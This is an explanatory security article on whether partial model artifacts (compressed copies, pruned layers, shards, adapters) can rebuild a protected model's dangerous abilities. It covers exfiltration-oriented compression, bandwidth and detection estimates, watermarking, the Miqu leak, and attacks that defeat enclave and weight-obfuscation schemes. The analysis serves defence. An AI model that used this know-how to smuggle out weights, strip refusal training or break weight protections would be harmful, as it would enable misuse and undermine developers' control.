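# Which partial model artifacts are enough to reconstruct a dangerous capability

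## What does it mean for part of a model to be enough?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. What it can do depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell only access to the output. They do this partly for commercial reasons and partly because some of these models have dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out an attack on a computer network from start to finish. The companies want to be able to refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, which they can't do if someone has a private copy of the weights.

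Besides the weights, training and running a model produces other things that can get out, such as compressed copies, saved intermediate versions, small add-on files, lists of internal numbers and the model's answers. Anything of this sort that someone can copy is an artifact. Artifacts range in size from a rack of disks to an email attachment. Whether one is enough to rebuild a dangerous capability depends as much on what the person holding it already has as on what it contains.

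### From tokens to scores

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make four tokens on average, according to a study on securing model weights by RAND (2024), a US research organisation. For example, the South Korean model A.X K2 has 688 billion weights and a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

The model first looks up each token in a table, which gives a list of 7,168 numbers. This list then passes through 61 layers. In each layer, a component called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a second component, the feed-forward part, transforms the result. The layer adds its output to the list and passes the list on. This running list is called the hidden state, and by the last layer it contains the information the model uses to predict the next token.

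To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. This produces 163,840 scores, called logits. The software converts them to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. It then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole process.

All of these steps use weights, but some hold far more than others. A.X K2 splits the feed-forward part of its layers into 256 "experts" and uses only eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active. As a result, only 33 billion weights are active at a time. Judging by the model's dimensions, the experts hold well over nine tenths of the total. Stealing only the 33 billion weights active for one token would not be enough, because the model will use different experts for the next token.

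### What training leaves behind

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that describe their training in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) sets out every stage for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The first stage is pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts every weight to make the right one a little more likely. The second stage uses 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it maths and code, and the third uses long documents. These three stages produce the base model.

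Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Olmo 3 was first fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, targeted dataset) on examples of good answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, such as solutions that a program can check. Developers generally do safety training during post-training too, adding dangerous requests and training the model to refuse them.

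For the 32-billion-weight model, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Post-training still seems to add to a model's ability as well as shape its manners. Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at each post-training stage, and they had already put instructions and worked reasoning into the earlier training material. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of six base models with their finished versions, argues that post-training changes how a model reads out what it represents. If that's right, a base model may represent more than its outputs show.

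Each stage leaves files behind. The table gives their rough sizes for A.X K2, calculated from its dimensions at two bytes (16 bits) per number unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Artifact | What it is | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | all 688 billion numbers | 1.4 terabytes |
| Quantized copy | the same weights at 4 bits each | 344 gigabytes |
| Checkpoint | all the weights as they stood at one moment in training | 1.4 terabytes each |
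| Output matrix | the step from hidden state to logits | 2.3 gigabytes |
| Adapter (LoRA) | pairs of thin matrices whose products modify the weights | 112 megabytes |
| Hidden states | every layer's output for a 1,000-token text | 870 megabytes |
| Logits | scores for one next token | 330 kilobytes |
| Steering vector | a direction added to the hidden state at one layer | 14 kilobytes |
| Embedding | one list of 7,168 numbers standing for a text | 14 kilobytes |
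| Answer | 1,000 tokens of plain text | 5 kilobytes |

A 7,168 by 7,168 matrix has 51 million entries. An adapter leaves the matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, here 7,168 by 16 and 16 by 7,168, which have 229,376 entries between them. The adapter row in the table assumes four such pairs in every layer.

An artifact's size matters for security because terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than kilobytes, as RAND points out about frontier weights, but size is a poor guide to danger. The steering vector is about a hundred-millionth the size of the weights, and how much an outsider gains from it depends on how it helps.

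### Being the model, unlocking one, teaching one

The simplest case is an artifact that is the model, or nearly so, such as a compressed copy or a late checkpoint. RAND lists only two other things that a thief with the full weights would need. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, meaning the layout of layers and matrices, which the thief might infer from the weights. Training GPT-4, by contrast, reportedly cost $78 million. These are 2024 figures for older models, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is why people worry about weights.

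An artifact can also unlock an ability that something such as refusal training suppresses in another model the outsider can obtain. A very small file may be enough, because it doesn't have to contain the knowledge, but it can't take the outsider beyond what that model is able to do.

An artifact can also be enough if it can be used to train another model. In distillation, a weaker model (the student) is trained on a stronger model's (the teacher's) answers and becomes able to do things it could not do before. This requires a student model good enough to be worth training, computing power to train it, and usually a lot of answers.

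Unlocking and teaching are easy to confuse because both make a public model that did badly at a dangerous task do well once somebody applies the artifact. To tell them apart, you have to compare the model with the artifact against the same public model after a serious attempt to get the ability out of it by other means. If the artifact gives no gain over that baseline, it only unlocked an ability the model already had. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) took a version of this precaution in a chemistry experiment by starting from open models that others had already altered never to refuse. That rules out refusals as the explanation for a gain, but not every other kind of hidden ability.

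The same distinction applies to safeguards. Some, such as refusal training, are part of the weights, so any copy includes them. Others, such as output filters and account checks, run on the developer's servers and aren't copied with the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. So a model that refuses every dangerous request on its public website may still be very dangerous once someone else has its weights. What an artifact could give away should therefore be judged against the protected model stripped of its safeguards, not against the version customers see.

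### Measuring the gap recovered

A number helps here. Call the best that anyone can do with openly available models and information the public baseline. Test three things on the same task: the baseline, the protected model, and whatever the outsider manages to rebuild with the artifact. Then

gap recovered = (rebuilt − baseline) / (protected − baseline)

A ratio of zero means the artifact added nothing, and a ratio of one means the outsider does as well as the protected model on that test. Kaunismaa and colleagues use the same ratio and call it "performance gap recovered".

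*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish the weights. The top US models averaged 76.2%, a gap of 44 points. Suppose someone uses a leaked artifact to build a model that scores 49.8%. That is 17.6 points above the Kimi K3 baseline, so the artifact recovered 40% of the gap (17.6 / 44).

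Whether recovering 40% of the gap is enough depends on the score at which real harm begins, which the formula doesn't include. For a harm threshold T, the share of the gap an outsider needs to recover is (T − baseline) / (protected − baseline). If T is 70%, that share is 86%, so the rebuilt model is far short, and even an artifact that recovered 80% of the gap would only reach a score of 67.4%. If T is 35%, the share is 6%, and an artifact that recovers 10% of the gap crosses the threshold with a score of 36.6%. If the baseline is already above T, the outsider doesn't need the artifact.

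The low-share case has a real example in AISI's test "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. Earlier open-weight models had stalled well before the end. If their success rate is taken as zero, Kimi K3 went only a seventh of the way to the best closed model. But an attacker can retry, and if attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single try with the best closed model. However, one success in ten is a tiny sample, and the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, repeated failures might well set off alarms and get the attacker thrown out.

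The ratio can also be noisy because it divides one difference by another. When the protected model is only slightly ahead, small errors in the scores can change the ratio a lot. Scores on one test are also a poor guide to scores on another, so a share measured on cyberattack tasks shouldn't be applied to biology.

### A baseline that moves

The baseline is the part of the formula most likely to go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. On it, Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, scores 155.3. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model available at the time, scores 148.2. Imagine an artifact from the closed model that let someone build a system scoring 152. In February it would have recovered 54% of the gap. Then in April Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, and the same artifact was worth 11%. Nothing about the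 artifact had changed. (Epoch's uncertainty range for each of these models is about ten points wide, so the precise percentages mean very little, which rather proves the point about noise.)

By December 2026 the baseline had risen considerably further. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index on which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on December 3. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further post-training, so the baseline apparently rose this time without a new pretraining run.

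For offensive cyber work, the lag looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that estimate for Epoch AI in October, based on a different open model, GLM-5.3. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its newest results, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the gap has broadly held since then while both open and closed models have become more capable.

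The true gap may be wider than these numbers. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers tune towards tests they can see. These comparisons also use only released models. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which a thief might target.

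The baseline also depends on who obtains the artifact. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), or 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. A government or a company can run a model that large, but a hobbyist with a gaming computer is limited to smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. A leaked file small enough for the hobbyist to use could therefore be worth a lot to the hobbyist and nothing to the government.

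The answer can change within months. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was at the closed frontier, and an artifact that reproduced its hacking ability would have closed the whole gap. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. On that measure, the protected score and the baseline are now about equal, so the bottom of the fraction is close to zero and the artifact has almost nothing left to recover. The artifact is still valuable for any ability where Mythos 5 remains ahead of the open models.

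## Is a compressed copy as good as the original?

A quantized copy keeps every weight but stores each one less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, a well-made copy of a large model does about as well as the original on nearly every test developers have published. Below 4 bits, the copy can do much worse, especially if the model is small or the task is hard. The most extreme claims about how small a stolen model could be go well beyond the evidence.

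### Rounding weights to a grid

Take four weights: 0.42, −0.13, 0.06 and −0.70. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software lays an evenly spaced grid over the weights and moves each one to the nearest point. A common choice is to use the whole numbers from −7 to 7 (leaving one value spare) and divide the largest weight by 7 to get the step size:

step = 0.70 / 7 = 0.10

Dividing each weight by the step and rounding gives 4, −1, 1 and −7. The file stores these small whole numbers and the step. To run the copy, the software multiplies each number by the step and gets 0.40, −0.10, 0.10 and −0.70. Each weight has changed by at most half a step, or 0.05.

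Each bit removed roughly doubles the step. With 8 bits, the numbers run from −127 to 127, and the largest possible error is under 0.003. With 2 bits, they run from −1 to 1, and the four weights become 0.70, 0, 0 and −0.70, which is a fairly poor approximation of the originals.

Models still work after rounding because each number they compute is a sum over thousands of weights, and the rounding errors, some up and some down, largely cancel. A single very large weight can spoil this by stretching the grid. If a weight of 7.0 shared the grid above, the step would be 1.0 and three of the four original weights would round to zero. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) attributes the poor results of plain 4-bit integers to this stretching. The usual fix is to give each small group of weights its own step. NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has one 8-bit step for every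 16 weights, so it uses 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per weight.

Compressed model files are slightly larger than their nominal bit width implies because developers keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) calculates bits per parameter as 8S/N, where S is the file size in bytes and N is the number of parameters. The 4-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Super takes up 74.987 gigabytes for 124.453 billion parameters, or 4.82 bits per parameter.

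### What the copies lose

Kurtic and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports that compressing them to an 8-bit floating-point format caused losses smaller than the measurement noise.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports results for a 375-billion-weight open model that shrinks from 758 to 230 gigabytes at 4 bits. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 85.8 to 85.4. Even that small loss may not come from compressing the weights, because the released version also rounds activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it runs, to 4 bits. When the developers rounded only the weights, the copy scored 86.9. These were single runs, so the differences are probably noise, but the weights-only result is more relevant to theft because a stolen file contains only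 weights, and a thief can run them with activations at any precision.

None of these developers tested dangerous abilities directly. Their closest tests were of agentic software work, which uses many of the same skills as hacking. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that its 4.82-bit copy scored 71.07 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while the original scored 71.10. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the copy scored 62.8 and the original 60.7. Across 36 benchmarks, the copy kept a median of 99.62% of the original's score. NVIDIA had briefly trained the copy to imitate the original after rounding it, but even before that training, the copy kept about 99% of the original's score on a smaller set of tests.

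For some models, the 4-bit file is the original. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and a DeepSeek release among the models whose developers ship the experts at 4 bits. According to DeepSeek, that release's family includes V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. Compressing to one bit per weight makes a 16-bit file 16 times smaller, but if the server already holds 4-bit weights, the result is only four times smaller.

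Compression reduces accuracy more with fewer bits and in smaller models. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested several rounding methods on the same models, and *ThinkBit* (2026) went down to 2 bits, with extra training to limit the loss. Both used problems from AIME, a difficult US maths contest for school students. The table gives the percentage correct, with the worst and best methods where there were several.

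| Model | Bits | Original | Copy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion weights | 4 | 94.4 | 93.6 | *K2-Horizon* |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4 | 86.7 | 83.3 to 86.7 | Lian and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 3 | 86.7 | 63.3 to 83.3 | Lian and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 2 | 73.6 | 57.7 | *ThinkBit* |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4 | 76.7 | 50.0 to 80.0 | Lian and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 3 | 76.7 | 20.0 to 63.3 | Lian and colleagues |
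| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 2 | 41.4 | 12.3 | *ThinkBit* |

Lian and colleagues used only 30 AIME questions, and the copy that scored higher than its original got only one more right. The 50.0 comes from plain rounding to the nearest grid point. More careful methods, which use sample text to work out which errors matter most, did far better at the same size.

Damage from compression may not show up on easy tests. The 3-bit copy that fell to 20.0 on AIME still scored 57 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with the original's 60. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a milder case in a 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama, which lost 1.3 points on the knowledge test MMLU and 3.8 on school maths problems. Small errors have more chances to add up over a long task such as a network attack, so a badly compressed model would plausibly lose its hacking ability before its textbook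 knowledge.

Copies damaged by compression also write longer reasoning. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a 3-bit copy of a 1.5-billion-weight model wrote 23,400 tokens of reasoning per maths problem, compared with 5,200 for the original, while its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%.

Very large models seem to tolerate even 2 bits fairly well. *GSQ* (2026) cut most of the expert weights of Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights in all, from 4 bits to 2. The copy stayed close to the original on AIME but dropped on GPQA Diamond, perhaps because the sample text that guided the compression was mostly maths and code. So a copy could keep its coding ability while losing some of its chemistry, and a maths score wouldn't reveal it. (Rounding can also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove by unlearning.)

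In the earlier cyberattack example, the protected models scored 76.2 and the public baseline scored 32.2. A copy that kept 99% of the protected score would recover 98% of the gap between them. A copy that kept 78%, as the 2-bit Qwen3 14B did on AIME, would score about 59 and recover around 62% of the gap. If open models then reached 60, the second copy would offer no advantage over them, while the first would still be about 15 points ahead.

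Compression also lets people with less hardware use the file. Just holding K2-Horizon's weights in memory takes ten 80-gigabyte GPUs at 16 bits per weight and three at 4 bits. *K2-Horizon* reports that the 4-bit version of a related model with 36 billion weights ran on a desktop Mac, using 26.5 gigabytes of memory.

### Compressing a model in order to steal it

Ordinary quantization has to produce a model that runs fast while compressed. A thief only needs a file small enough to smuggle out, and can spend a long time rebuilding the model afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested how much further compression can go under these looser conditions.

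Their method uses codebooks instead of a grid. The software cuts each layer's weights into short groups, and a clustering algorithm finds a limited set of typical groups, which make up the codebook. For each group, the file stores only the number of the best-fitting entry. If a group has eight weights and the codebook has 256 entries, that number takes 8 bits, or one bit per weight, plus a little for the codebook itself. The software can then build another codebook for the remaining errors, which takes more bits but brings the copy closer to the original.

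Unpacking the file gives a full set of weights that are all somewhat wrong. Further training on ordinary public text and instruction data repairs them. This training can adjust the weights freely because they never have to fit back into the codebook.

Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, scores 56.5 on MMLU, and a copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight scored 54.9 after repair training on a billion tokens. A copy of the same size made with AQLM, a leading conventional method, scored 23.5, no better than guessing among four options. Brown and colleagues also gave the same repair training to a model with random weights, and it scored 25.6. The training alone taught it essentially nothing that MMLU measures, so the first copy's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

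The 1.6-point difference is weak evidence that the copy is as good as the original, because MMLU is a kind of test that can miss damage. The copy's prediction error on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but the ratio is about 14 (16 divided by 1.15).

The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. Compressed to 1.52 bits per weight with the codebook method, it scored 48.5, well above AQLM's 34.0 but 22 points below the uncompressed model's 70.5. That loss is about half the gap between the uncompressed model's score and guessing. The compressed copy also scored below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-weight model, which anyone can download. At 3 bits, the codebook method and AQLM were level.

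The 7B copy got only 50 million tokens of repair, a twentieth of what the small model got. More training might close much of the gap, but Brown and colleagues report no such run. For dangerous capabilities, the most important unknown is whether public text could restore a rare skill that the developer built through expensive reinforcement learning, such as carrying out a long network attack.

The most alarming number, a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, is supported only by weight error, the average squared difference between the original weights and the compressed ones. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the Llama 3 copies. A small weight error doesn't guarantee a working model. If every weight is around 0.01, replacing them all with zero gives an error of just 0.0001, but the resulting model can do nothing. The 160-fold figure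 is a good reason to run those evaluations, but it doesn't show how small a useful stolen copy could be.

### How long a copy takes to get out

The time needed to move a stolen model over a network is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave:

days = (number of weights × bits per weight) / outbound bits per day

Brown and colleagues applied this to an imaginary 1.8-trillion-weight model, meant to resemble GPT-4. They assume a thief could sustain at most 600 megabytes a day from a service that sends only text, and 30.6 gigabytes a day from one that also sends images. They put the chance of detection at 0.1% per day. The table applies those figures to four file sizes.

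| Bits per weight | Size | Days, text only | Chance of finishing undetected, text only | Days, text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 terabytes | 6,000 | 0.2% | 118 |
| 4.5 | 1.0 terabyte | 1,688 | 18% | 33 |
| 2 | 450 gigabytes | 750 | 47% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 113 gigabytes | 188 | 83% | 3.7 |

The bottom row uses the 32-fold compression that Brown and colleagues assume. Their closest test, 0.58 bits on the 1.5-billion-weight model, lowered the MMLU score by 8 points. Only the 4.5-bit row has solid evidence behind it, and that compression already cuts the time by more than two thirds.

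The results are just as sensitive to the detection rate, which is basically a guess. If the daily chance of detection were 2% instead of 0.1%, the thief's chance of success with the half-bit copy on the text-only service would drop from 83% to about 2%. The model also leaves out the heavy computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which might expose the thief.

A bandwidth limit should be based on the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be far smaller than the file on disk. Making the theft take 1,000 days requires limiting what a thief can send to 3.6 gigabytes a day for the 16-bit file, but only 1 gigabyte a day for the 4.5-bit copy.

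A cap on total traffic can't go anywhere near that low on a busy server, because customers need their answers. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about 30 kilobytes of text, or 3 terabytes a day. With a cap at exactly that level and no inspection of outgoing traffic, the whole uncompressed model could leave in 29 hours, and the 4.5-bit copy in about eight. A busy server therefore needs traffic inspection as well as a cap. The cap can be much tighter on machines that store weights but don't serve customers. Brown and colleagues discuss a 2024 proposal for upload limits by Ryan Greenblatt, who also suggests compressing the answers so that the cap can be lower. The SL5 security standard has its own bandwidth rules.

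### Marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to be harder to compress, but this raised the cost by only 3 to 10%. They had more hope for a watermark that would let a developer trace a stolen copy. The watermark makes tiny changes to many weights in one layer to encode 128 bits that record when and where a particular copy was in use. An error-correcting code lets the developer read the message even if some bits get flipped. Adding the watermark takes a tenth of a second on one GPU.

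The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, with under 3% of the raw bits wrong and the full message recovered. That is encouraging, but the repair training in the same paper used at least 40 times as many tokens and came after codebooks had replaced every weight with an approximation. Brown and colleagues report no test of the watermark on a compressed and repaired copy, or against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark also doesn't prevent theft. It may help the developer find the leak and take legal action, but other people may have the file by then.

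### The Mistral leak

In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on the message board 4chan. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early community tests it matched or beat Mixtral, then the best open model from the French company Mistral. In one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4. The tests were informal, but people noticed that the file was unusually good well before they knew where it came from.

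Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, explained the leak in a post dated 31 January, which TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak Miqu 70B and Mistral 70B* (2024) reproduced. An employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", according to Mensch's statement in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's openly available Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few selected customers quickly. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre GPU.

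In a thread titled *Might consider attribution* on the model's download page, one commenter wondered whether the leaker had quantized the model to remove the watermark. Another replied that the file was a quantized version Mistral had shared with its partners. Mensch's account fits the second explanation. The customer already had a working compressed copy, so no limit on the traffic leaving Mistral's own servers would have stopped the leak.

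## How much of the weights must be taken before the rest can be rebuilt?

A thief may get only part of a model, either because the developer notices the traffic or because the model is split across several machines and the thief has broken into only one. In their theft model, Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is "far less valuable" than a full one, and they count a theft as failed if the developer detects it before the transfer finishes. Research on shrinking models suggests that the assumption about value roughly holds for some halves of a model but not for others.

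Which part of the weights a thief gets depends partly on how the developer divides the model across machines. One machine might hold several consecutive layers, some experts from every layer, or a slice of every matrix. Engineers call any such piece a shard.

### Why a model can lose layers

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is a sum:

final state = starting vector + output of layer 1 + ... + output of last layer

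Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum and also changes the input to every later layer. If the deleted layer made only a small change, the next layer still gets nearly the same input as before, and the deletion does little harm. Deleting an early layer should do more harm, because the error passes through more layers.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested this by deleting layers from open models with up to 70 billion weights. They measured the angle between the hidden state entering a block of layers and the one leaving it, then deleted the block with the smallest angle. This was usually a deep block, though the last layer changes the state a lot and has to stay. They then repaired the model with a little more training on web text, which a single GPU could handle.

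Llama-2-70B could lose up to roughly half of its layers before its MMLU score collapsed to the level of random guessing. The collapse came earlier in other models, after removing about 35% of layers from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen family.

MMLU scores overstate how much ability remains after layers are removed, as they did for compression. Scores on school maths problems fell as soon as any layers were removed, even in Llama-2-70B. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers hold much of the knowledge and the deeper ones do more of the reasoning. If so, a thief who got the early layers and the last one might recover a lot of textbook chemistry but not the ability to carry out a long network attack.

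### Shrinking models on purpose

A halved model can do better than that with much more repair training. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, cut NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 from 15.6 to 8.3 billion weights. They ran the model on 1,024 sample texts to find its least active parts, removed those, and trained what was left on 94 billion tokens to match the original model's probabilities for each next token. The smaller model scored 63.8 on MMLU, compared with 66.6 for the original, and scored slightly higher than the original on school maths.

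The surviving weights accounted for much of the pruned models' performance. After a short training run of 1.8 billion tokens, the pruned versions had a prediction error of 2.05 to 2.16, compared with 3.95 for a model of similar size that started from random weights. On average, the best pruned version gave the correct next token nearly seven times as much probability as the model that started from random weights.

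NVIDIA later repeated the exercise on Llama 3.1 8B, cutting it to about 4 billion weights (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, 2024). *UniComp* (2026) puts the whole job at 194 billion tokens, including 100 billion to adapt the teacher first, and estimates 2.3 to 7.5 days on about 256 GPUs. A well-funded thief could afford that but wouldn't have the teacher, which is the complete model.

Mixture-of-experts models may not need any repair after losing some of their weights. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) scores each expert by how strongly the router (the component that picks experts for each token) weights it and how large its output is, averaged over the tokens that use it. It then deletes the lowest-scoring experts and lets the router choose among the rest. With half the experts deleted and no retraining, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost at most 2% on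 code generation. Deleting half the experts removes nearly half the file, because experts hold most of the weights in these models.

| Source | Model | Share removed | Repair | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | up to roughly half the layers | 164 or 328 million tokens | MMLU nearly unchanged, maths worse from the start |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Nemotron-4 15B | 47% of weights | 94 billion tokens, with the intact model as teacher | 96% on MMLU, 89% on the coding test HumanEval |
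| Lasby and colleagues | Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder-480B | half the experts | none | at least 98% on code generation |

Even so, the shrunken Nemotron recovered none of the original model's lead over openly available models. On MMLU, it scored about the same as Mistral 7B and slightly below Llama 3 8B.

### Models split between protected and open hardware

Security researchers have studied incomplete copies more directly, because some companies want to run their models on customers' devices without letting customers copy them. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that even the device's owner can't read. A whole model can run up to 50 times slower inside an enclave, so designers put only part of the model there and leave the rest on an ordinary GPU. A customer who reads the GPU's memory and tries to fill in the hidden part is in much the same position as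 a thief with an incomplete copy.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) attacks five such designs. It assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture, has the public model the owner started from, and can get the protected model to label a small number of examples, fewer than 1% of its training data. The attacker copies the exposed weights into the public model, keeps the public weights where none were exposed, and trains the result on the labelled examples.

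SOTER, one of the designs, hides a random fifth of the layers and multiplies the exposed ones by a secret number. Because the selection is random, the hidden layers weren't chosen to make the attack easier. In a test with ResNet18, a small image classifier, the complete model got 81.6% of images right and the rebuilt one 79.3%. An attacker with the public model and the labels but none of the private weights got 15.4%. Rebuilding the model therefore closed 96% of the gap between that baseline and the complete model. Over all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the share ranged from 25% to 99% and averaged 79%.

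These numbers are striking for a random loss of layers, but the public model makes the attack much easier. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so the public model's layers are close substitutes for the missing ones. A frontier model that a company trained from scratch has no closely related public model. The leaked Mistral model had one, Llama 2, so an incomplete copy of the Mistral model would probably have been much easier to complete.

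The follow-up work on language models depends on the same assumption. Many designs put all the large matrices on the open GPU but disguise them by shuffling and rescaling their columns. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, noticed that neither operation changes a column's direction, and that fine-tuning barely changes it. An attacker can therefore match each disguised column to the most similar one in the public model and undo the shuffle. The matching was over 98% accurate, and the rebuilt models did almost as well as undisguised copies. The experiments used small, old models such as BERT and GPT-2.

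Wang and colleagues proposed a stronger disguise called ArrowCloak, which was broken about a year later. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents one successful attack. Zhou, Li and colleagues present another in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), and their attack also defeats two other recent designs. They tested it on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, again with access to the public model. They also propose a replacement, but have tested it only against their existing attack, not against a version adapted to defeat it.

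None of this applies to hardware that can protect the whole computation. Zhou and colleagues leave out NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which have their own protected modes. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked this kind of protection fourth in importance among measures for securing AI.

### Keeping only the first layers secret

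*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a small missing piece can ruin a copy. The attacker in the paper has every weight outside the withheld layers, knows the architecture of those layers, can query the complete model, and can even see the vectors that the withheld layers produce. The attacker has no matching public model to start from, so they initialize the replacement layers randomly and train them on 51,000 examples.

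Hiding the first two layers of Llama2-70B, or 2.5% of the total, was enough to defeat this attack. The rebuilt model kept on average 21.9% of the original's score across 16 benchmarks, about the same as when everything was hidden (22.8%). Much of that remainder is lucky guessing on multiple-choice questions, since the scores on maths and code were practically zero. When only the last layer was hidden, the rebuilt model kept 77.9%. (The output matrix after it is not safe either, as queries alone can sometimes reveal it.)

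More examples didn't help much when the first layer was hidden. On the smaller Llama2-7B, going from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the share kept only from 25.3% to 25.8%, compared with a rise from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last layer was hidden. The best layer to hide also varies by model. Hiding any one of roughly the first 14 layers worked in Llama2-7B, but only the very first ones worked in the smaller Phi-2, and the middle layers were best in the tiny OPT-350M.

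The evidence does not show that keeping two layers secret would stop a determined thief. If an example averages 200 tokens, 500,000 examples come to 100 million tokens, about a thousandth of what NVIDIA used for repair. All three attacks also start the missing layers from random numbers, whereas a thief might try skipping those layers or copying some from another model. Huang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for hiding early layers, but it concerns a simplified, infinitely deep model with no feed-forward parts.

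*Taylor Unswift* (2024) reports a similar failure with a different part missing. Its attack replaced hidden feed-forward weights in Llama-3-8B with random ones and trained them to imitate the original's output. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely choices for the next token, rose from under 13 in the original to around 260 in the rebuilt model.

So how much of the model is missing matters less than what the thief can replace it with. A random fifth of the layers could often be replaced with layers from a closely matching public model, while a model missing only 2.5% stayed broken when the replacement started as random numbers and got modest training. A thief replacing a frontier model's missing layers is closer to the second case, but could spend far more on training than anyone has in these experiments.

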